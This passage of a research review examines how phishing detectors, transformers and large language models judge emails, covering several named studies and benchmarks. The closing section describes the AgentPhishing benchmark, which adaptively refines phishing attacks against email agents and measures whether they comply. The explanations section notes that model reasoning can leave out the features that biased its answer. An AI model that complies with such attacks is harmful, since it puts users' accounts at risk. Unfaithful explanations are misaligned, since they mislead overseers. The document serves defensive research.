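Direct tests on genuine security notices, invoices and deadline reminders appear to be rare. Some benchmarks deliberately exclude legitimate emails with alarming wording. *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026) tests AI email assistants on 1,000 generated legitimate emails, including receipts, delivery updates and account welcome messages, but its generation rules forbade urgent language, verification requests and prompts for credentials. The low false-positive rates on that benchmark therefore don't measure how often detectors flag alarming legitimate mail, and the paper describes the rates as conditional on the benchmark.

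*Context-Aware Phishing Email Detection Using Machine Learning and NLP* reports that its detector misclassified marketing emails as phishing, and attributes this to shared phrases such as "limited time", "act now" and "expires". That explanation is plausible, but the paper also lists promotional offers as an overlap with phishing, so urgency may not be the only cause. Retesting the emails with only the urgent phrases removed would show whether those phrases caused the errors. The paper suggests using a list of trusted marketing domains or flagging only emails that score above 95%, though the higher threshold would also let more phishing through.

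*A Robust and Explainable Transformer-Based Framework for Phishing Email Detection* (2025) includes a genuine security alert that a transformer detector flagged with a phishing score of 0.59. "Security", "secure", "update" and "account" raised the score, but so did the ordinary word "your", which also raised the scores of two real phishing emails in the paper's examples. Those two scored 0.98 and 0.99, so a threshold of 0.60 would have let the alert through and still caught both. A single example can't show how often this happens or whether such a threshold would work on other mail.

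Other studies measure false alarms without separating emails by tone. *PiMRef* (2025) found that SpamAssassin and Rspamd, another established filter, rarely raised false alarms but missed most of the phishing. Some of the false alarms from the paper's own detector were suspicious emails labelled as legitimate in a public collection. Such labelling errors matter when the false-positive limit is strict. If 1% of the supposedly legitimate emails in a test are really phishing, a perfect detector will appear to have a false-positive rate of 1%.

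A useful test would therefore need carefully checked labels and many more urgent legitimate emails than NEST-Phish contains. Even with no false alarms, the test would need about 300 such emails to show with 95% confidence that the true false-alarm rate is below 1%. Each email should have a calm version with the same sender and request, so that a difference in the scores could be attributed to the wording.

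## Whether transformers and large language models judge the request rather than the wording

A transformer can in principle distinguish "Reply with your password" from "Never reply with your password". The usual evidence that transformers do this in practice is their accuracy. In a 2025 comparison of fourteen models on ten datasets, BERT classified 98.99% of a merged collection correctly and RoBERTa 99.08%. On average, the two beat the conventional word-count classifiers by 4.7%.

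The gap between BERT and RoBERTa is nine emails in 10,000, which a few wrong labels could produce. The larger gap between the transformers and the word-count models may partly come from how the researchers prepared the text. They removed links, punctuation and extra spaces before training the word-count models but gave the transformers the raw emails, so the transformers could use formatting that the other models never received. They also labelled all the spam as phishing, so some of the extra emails that the transformers classified correctly may be advertisements.

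A transformer could also improve by using context without judging the request. Email programs often introduce quoted text with a line such as "On Tuesday, Anna wrote:". The words are ordinary, but their sequence is typical of a conversation, and much of the legitimate mail in the old collections came from mailing lists. A transformer could therefore learn to use this word order as a sign of legitimate mail, even though it is a marker of the corpus.

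### Shuffling the words

One test of whether a detector uses context is to shuffle the words of each email and count how many verdicts change. A detector that counts single words can't change its verdict, because shuffling leaves the counts alone. These two messages, for example, contain the same nine words:

- "Do not call the bank. Send us your password."
- "Do not send us your password. Call the bank."

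The first is a fraud and the second is good advice, but a detector that counts only single words gives them the same score. One that also counts two-word phrases can at least tell "not call" from "not send".

For a transformer, the useful figure is the share of above-chance performance that survives:

share kept = (accuracy after shuffling − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

If shuffling the words lowered a detector's accuracy on a balanced test set from 99% to 95%, the detector would keep 45 of its 49 percentage points above chance, or 92%, which would suggest that word order affected few of its verdicts.

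A high score on shuffled emails may reflect the emails as much as the detector. A person could probably recognise a shuffled advance-fee letter too, because few honest emails mention a dead general and a fortune. A low score is also ambiguous, because shuffled text is unlike the model's training data and may cause errors for that reason alone. Pairs like the two messages about the bank avoid both problems, because each is natural English and only the request differs. A transformer that flags both messages fails the sensitivity test, even if its benchmark accuracy is high.

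### What embeddings add to a word count

Hakim and colleagues separately varied how they represented emails and how they classified them. They represented emails by TF-IDF values or embeddings, and either trained a classifier on both phishing and legitimate mail or scored similarity to known phishing alone. The table gives results on DataPhish 2025 for detectors that used Nazario's phishing and SpamAssassin's legitimate mail.

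| Representation | Trained on both kinds of mail | Similarity to phishing only |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 98.2% recall, 22.9% false positives | 79.8% recall, 4.5% false positives |
| Embeddings | 99.7% recall, 20.2% false positives | 86.4% recall, 5.4% false positives |

Embeddings and TF-IDF give almost the same results in the first column, where the trained TF-IDF detector was slightly ahead with ideal thresholds at the strict 1% limit. In the second column, with the same kind of threshold, embeddings raise recall from 65.0% to 73.2%. If embeddings captured the request and TF-IDF captured only the wording, embeddings should have a clear advantage in both columns.

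A likely reason is that the similarity rule depends on matches with particular old emails, and new wording breaks a match based on words more easily than one based on meaning. But emails with similar meanings can make different requests. A warning about password theft shares its topic with an email that tries to steal passwords, so their embeddings may well be close.

The advantage also depends on the embedding model. At strict false-positive limits, the similarity detector's ranking scored 0.812 with a smaller open model, barely above the 0.804 with TF-IDF, and 0.863 with the commercial embeddings used in the table. On this scale, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

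Hakim and colleagues kept the embedding models fixed and trained only the classifier that used the embeddings, so none of these detectors was a fine-tuned transformer. Fine-tuning adjusts the whole network to the labels, which could make it more sensitive to requests or better at exploiting shortcuts.

### General models asked for a verdict

In zero-shot classification, the user describes the task in a prompt and supplies the email, and a large language model classifies it without training on labelled phishing emails. The model therefore can't learn shortcuts from a training set's labels, although its original training text may have included the public email collections.

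*Next-Generation Phishing* tested five models from 2024 on original and reworded emails, taking the majority verdict of three runs. GPT-4o reworded the emails, with instructions to remove urgency and other signs of alarm. The tables for these models have swapped columns, like the study's other tables, so the recall figures below are calculated from the number of phishing emails missed out of 400. The captions list both sets under the Nigerian Fraud collection, but the text describes the first as Nazario mail.

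| Model | First set: originals | Instructions only | With examples | Second set: originals | Instructions only | With examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 92.3% | 88.3% | 99.8% | 93.0% | 91.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 96.0% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 96.0% | 88.5% | 84.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 98.0% | 90.3% | 88.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3 | 99.3% | 92.5% | 86.5% | 99.0% | 95.3% | 91.8% |
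| Gemini 1.5 | 97.3% | 85.5% | 69.0% | 96.5% | 81.0% | 77.8% |

Between 1.5% and 5.3% of the legitimate emails set off false alarms. Every model missed more phishing after the rewording. In the first set, GPT-4o missed 47 of the emails it had reworded. In the second set, Gemini 1.5 scored about 19 points lower on the rewrites made with examples than on the originals. That drop was slightly larger than the 16 or 17 points that logistic regression with TF-IDF lost on the Nigerian mail.

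These models are now old, but nobody had trained them on the labels of these collections, so their drop in performance shows that tone can affect a detector even if it hasn't learned shortcuts from a phishing benchmark. Some of the missed emails may also have become harder for any reader to classify, because an honest provider might send a calm notice about a mailbox upgrade.

### Reasons that come after the verdict

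Language models can also generate explanations for their verdicts, which seem to show directly what the verdicts were based on. In one example from *Next-Generation Phishing*, Llama 3 classified five emails together, two legitimate and three fraudulent. It flagged all three frauds, and its explanation described two of them, both about a nearly full mailbox, as trying to create urgency and panic. After the rewording, it still flagged the third fraud, about a shipping fee, but classified both mailbox notices as legitimate. Its explanation described one notice as offering a convenient link "without creating a sense of urgency". The explanation for the other gave the same reason, but added that the sender's address did not look official, which could be a red flag.

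The researchers take these answers as a sign that the model relies on specific words and patterns. The changed verdicts support that reading better than the explanations do. A language model writes one token at a time, and each depends on the text so far. Llama 3 wrote the label first, so the probability of an answer is

P(label, reason | email) = P(label | email) × P(reason | email, label)

The model wrote "Legit" before it wrote anything about urgency, so its explanation can't have caused the label and is only a plausible continuation of it. The absence of urgency may still have caused the label, but the explanation doesn't establish this.

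Asking a model for its reasoning before its verdict lets the reasoning affect the verdict. The reasoning may still be incomplete. Hakim and colleagues cite a finding by Turpin and others that a model's written reasoning can leave out features that biased its answer.

Hakim and colleagues' system, CyberCane, reaches its verdict by a fixed calculation, so the real cause is known. A language model then writes an explanation from the recorded evidence. For one phishing email, the explanation wrongly cited the word "urgent" as a match for the system's rules. The word appeared only in the subject line, and the urgency rule checks only the body, so it did not affect the verdict. In a larger sample, an annotator judged 47 sentences that couldn't be checked mechanically and found about 62% of them supported by the evidence. Most of the sentences that contradicted the evidence concerned urgency or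 the type of attack. The percentage is rough because the annotator was one of the researchers and made many mistakes on other sentences. Although the model was explaining another program's verdict rather than its own, its error about "urgent" shows that an explanation can fit a familiar account of phishing and still give the wrong cause for a verdict.

An experiment on the wording would be better evidence than the explanation. Someone could put a deadline back into the mailbox notice that Llama 3 accepted, change nothing else, and repeat this for many notices. GPT-4o's rewording changed the greeting and the general tone as well as the urgency, so comparing its rewrites with the originals can't isolate the effect of any one change.

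### Newer models at a strict limit

In 2026, Hakim and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, about the purpose of each email. Their prompt defined phishing by its aim, such as stealing login details or money, or getting someone to open a harmful link or file. The model returned a phishing probability from 0 to 100, then a verdict, then a one-sentence reason.

The choice of older legitimate mail used to set the threshold had little effect on the model's false alarms, because the model had never learned from that mail what normal mail looked like. It flagged between 0.7% and 1.3% of legitimate DataPhish mail, but caught only 43.9% to 65.7% of the phishing.

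A better threshold would not have solved this. Even with a threshold chosen from the test labels to flag exactly 1% of legitimate mail, gpt-oss-120b caught at most 56.9% of the phishing, less than logistic regression on word counts did. When Hakim and colleagues allowed 10% of legitimate mail to be flagged, the model caught 96.6%. It therefore scored most phishing higher than most legitimate mail, but gave some legitimate emails very high scores.

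Llama 3.3 70B did much better, with 83.7% recall at the same 1% false-positive limit. Its recall was also 83.7% at its own fixed cut-off, where the false-positive rate was only 0.2%. Allowing five times as many false positives did not raise recall, perhaps because the model gave many emails the same few scores. The two models' results differ too much for either to represent language models in general. Hakim and colleagues ran gpt-oss-120b with little reasoning before its answer, so more reasoning might have improved its results.

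They then combined CyberCane with gpt-oss-120b, raising an alarm only when both flagged an email. The combination still flagged between 2.7% and 4.7% of legitimate mail, depending on the source of the older mail. In the most favourable case, 14% of legitimate mail passed the first stage. The language model alone flagged at most 8.4% of legitimate mail, so if the two detectors' errors were unrelated, the combined rate would have been about 1.2% at most. The detectors evidently shared many false alarms. Those emails may be ambiguous to any reader of the text, or both detectors may react to the same suspicious-sounding topics.

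### Seven versions of one email

The 2026 version of *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* tests language models on PhishFuzzer, which contains 3,300 real emails (phishing, spam and legitimate), each grouped with six generated variants. The variants keep the original's purpose but differ in length, from 4–8 sentences to 25–40, and in whether they name a well-known organisation or an invented one.

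The researchers tested Qwen 2.5 72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In the table, "text" means the subject and body, and "metadata" adds the sender, links and attachment names. The last two columns cover all three classes.

| Model and input | F1 for phishing | Phishing emails called legitimate | Groups with all seven right | Groups with all seven wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
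| Qwen, text | 0.893 | 1,190 | 52.9% | 15.5% |
| Qwen, text and metadata | 0.917 | 882 | 55.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini, text | 0.939 | 33 | 60.5% | 14.2% |
| Gemini, text and metadata | 0.958 | 13 | 62.9% | 14.9% |

With text alone, Gemini labelled 73.3% of the 23,100 emails correctly. If its errors had been random, it would have labelled all seven versions of an email correctly in about 11% of the groups (0.733⁷). It did so in 60.5%, so its label usually stayed the same despite large changes in an email's length and wording. Most of its errors were spam labelled as legitimate, and the difference between the two depends partly on what the recipient wants to read.

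Qwen was less stable on phishing. It called every version legitimate in 43 phishing groups, which account for at most 301 of its 1,190 misses. At least 889 misses, about three-quarters of the total, came from groups in which it labelled at least one version differently. The length, the organisation's name or the wording must have affected those verdicts, so Qwen failed the invariance test in those groups.

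Gemini missed far fewer phishing emails than Qwen, but from the text alone it also labelled 398 legitimate emails as phishing, compared with Qwen's 29. Some of Gemini's advantage in recall could therefore come from a lower threshold for calling an email phishing, though its higher F1 suggests that it also separated the classes better.

The paper attributes Gemini's consistency to the underlying logic of the emails rather than "brittle lexical patterns". Consistency alone can't establish this, because all seven versions share a topic as well as a purpose. A model that treated any email about mailbox storage as suspicious would also be consistent. The benchmark would need a harmless near-copy of each phishing email to distinguish these explanations.

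The improvement with metadata is hard to interpret too. The rules for generating variants required deceptive or invented domains in phishing emails but allowed real company domains in spam and legitimate mail, so a link could partly reveal the label. This may also explain why both models classified more spam as legitimate when given the metadata, a result the researchers describe as counterintuitive.

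Earlier exposure to the emails may also have affected the results. With text alone, Qwen did much worse on 300 privately collected emails than on the public ones. The researchers suspect that the public emails were in its training data, but the private set also included messages from companies' phishing exercises, so it may simply have been harder. One apparent error by Gemini was actually a labelling mistake in Nazario's collection, which marked a genuine enquiry from a researcher at MIT Lincoln Laboratory as phishing.

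### Finding the request before judging it

Some methods first identify what a message asks the recipient to do, then decide whether that request is suspicious. For "To add storage to your mailbox, reply with your password," the first step might record an action (reply), an item requested (a password) and a pretext (storage). It would record the same details for an urgent version of the same fraud, but would find no request in "Never reply with your password."

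If the second step uses only this record, rewording the message can't change the verdict unless it causes a mistake in the first step. That is a stronger guarantee than an ordinary classifier offers, but the problem moves to the first step, where a model could still extract the request by matching words.

In *Email Summarization to Assist Users in Phishing Identification*, Kashapov, Abuadbba and colleagues (2022) tagged 500 emails by hand with actions such as "click link" and "download file", then trained T5, a transformer that generates text, to find these actions in new messages. They used a second model to detect emotional pressure. They describe the results as preliminary and give no accuracy figures.

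Their main example shows how surface wording can still affect the result indirectly. The system found two requested actions and three emotional triggers in a fake antivirus notice, and correctly warned that the email was very likely phishing. But several of the tags for "authority" came from the confidentiality notice at the bottom, and honest companies add much the same notice to their mail.

The better recent models can usually identify what an email asks the reader to do. Before PhishFuzzer was built, two experts labelled 99 emails by the main action requested: following a link, opening an attachment, replying, or unknown. Five language models then labelled each email five times. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched the experts in all five runs on 97 emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 90 and GPT-5.2 on 87. Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model than the one in the later test, matched them on 61. These results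 don't show that the models use the request when asked only for a verdict. The request also doesn't establish whether an email is deceptive, since a newsletter and a phishing email can both ask the reader to follow a link.

Wu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting the Needle, Ignoring the Haystack*, argue that ordinary classifiers overfit to the changing stories in scam calls and miss the deceptive intent. Their detector looks for a fixed set of cues drawn from expert knowledge and combines them using logical rules. They report that it held up better than conventional methods when the type of service discussed in the calls changed.

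Such rules can be too strict. If a rule requires three cues and the first step finds each of them 95% of the time, with independent errors, the rule will catch only 0.95³, or about 86%, of the frauds that contain all three. Loosening the rule would catch more but bring back some false alarms. The rule would also miss any new kind of fraud that uses none of the cues on its fixed list.

### New stories and missing context

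Scammers change their stories, but a detector that had learned to judge requests should still recognize the same demand when the story is new. In *Detecting Continuously Evolving Scam Calls under Limited Annotation*, Ma, Su and colleagues build on this idea by having experts write general rules for scam and normal calls, which then guide a language model's prompts. The rules describe what scams have in common, so they need less revision when the story changes.

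*Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection* (2026) reports that general language models generalised better to unseen scams than fine-tuned models did, and that good prompts substantially improved the smaller general models. The paper suggests that knowledge from pretraining contributes. That knowledge could include news reports and official warnings about the scams in the test, so a scam absent from a fine-tuned model's training set may still be familiar to a general model. The result therefore doesn't show whether the general models can work out what the caller wants or are recognising scams they have seen described.

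Phone calls also test whether a model can follow who says what. *Towards Safer Calls for Everyone*, a benchmark for voice phishing, found that some large open models performed steadily across several tasks, but that accuracy was low on classifying a conversation's topic and recognising its structure, regardless of model size. A model may therefore classify such a call correctly while understanding the conversation rather poorly.

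Wang, Zhai and colleagues note in *Can You Walk Me Through It?* that a text message is too short to provide the context needed for a security judgement. Their system, SmishX, has a language model gather outside evidence, such as facts about the domain in a link, before it judges the message and explains its decision. This evidence can help where closer reading can't, such as when a thief copies a bank's notice exactly.

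### What an email assistant does

Language models increasingly handle email as agents, which choose actions instead of returning a label. *AgentPhishing* (2026) measures both whether an agent detects phishing and whether it complies with the malicious request. The benchmark includes existing phishing emails and new ones generated with attack instructions that the researchers refine using the target agent's responses. This makes the test harder than a fixed set of rewrites, because the researchers can adapt the attack to whatever the agent overlooks.

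Compliance is the more direct measure of how an agent treats a request, since an agent might call an email suspicious and still draft the reply that the attacker wants. The detection score is less specific, because it counts reporting, archiving, ignoring or unsubscribing as a safe response. An agent that ignored a phishing email because it looked like an unwanted newsletter would score the same as one that recognised the fraud. The benchmark also includes legitimate emails, on which those four actions count as errors, so an agent can't get high precision by ignoring everything.
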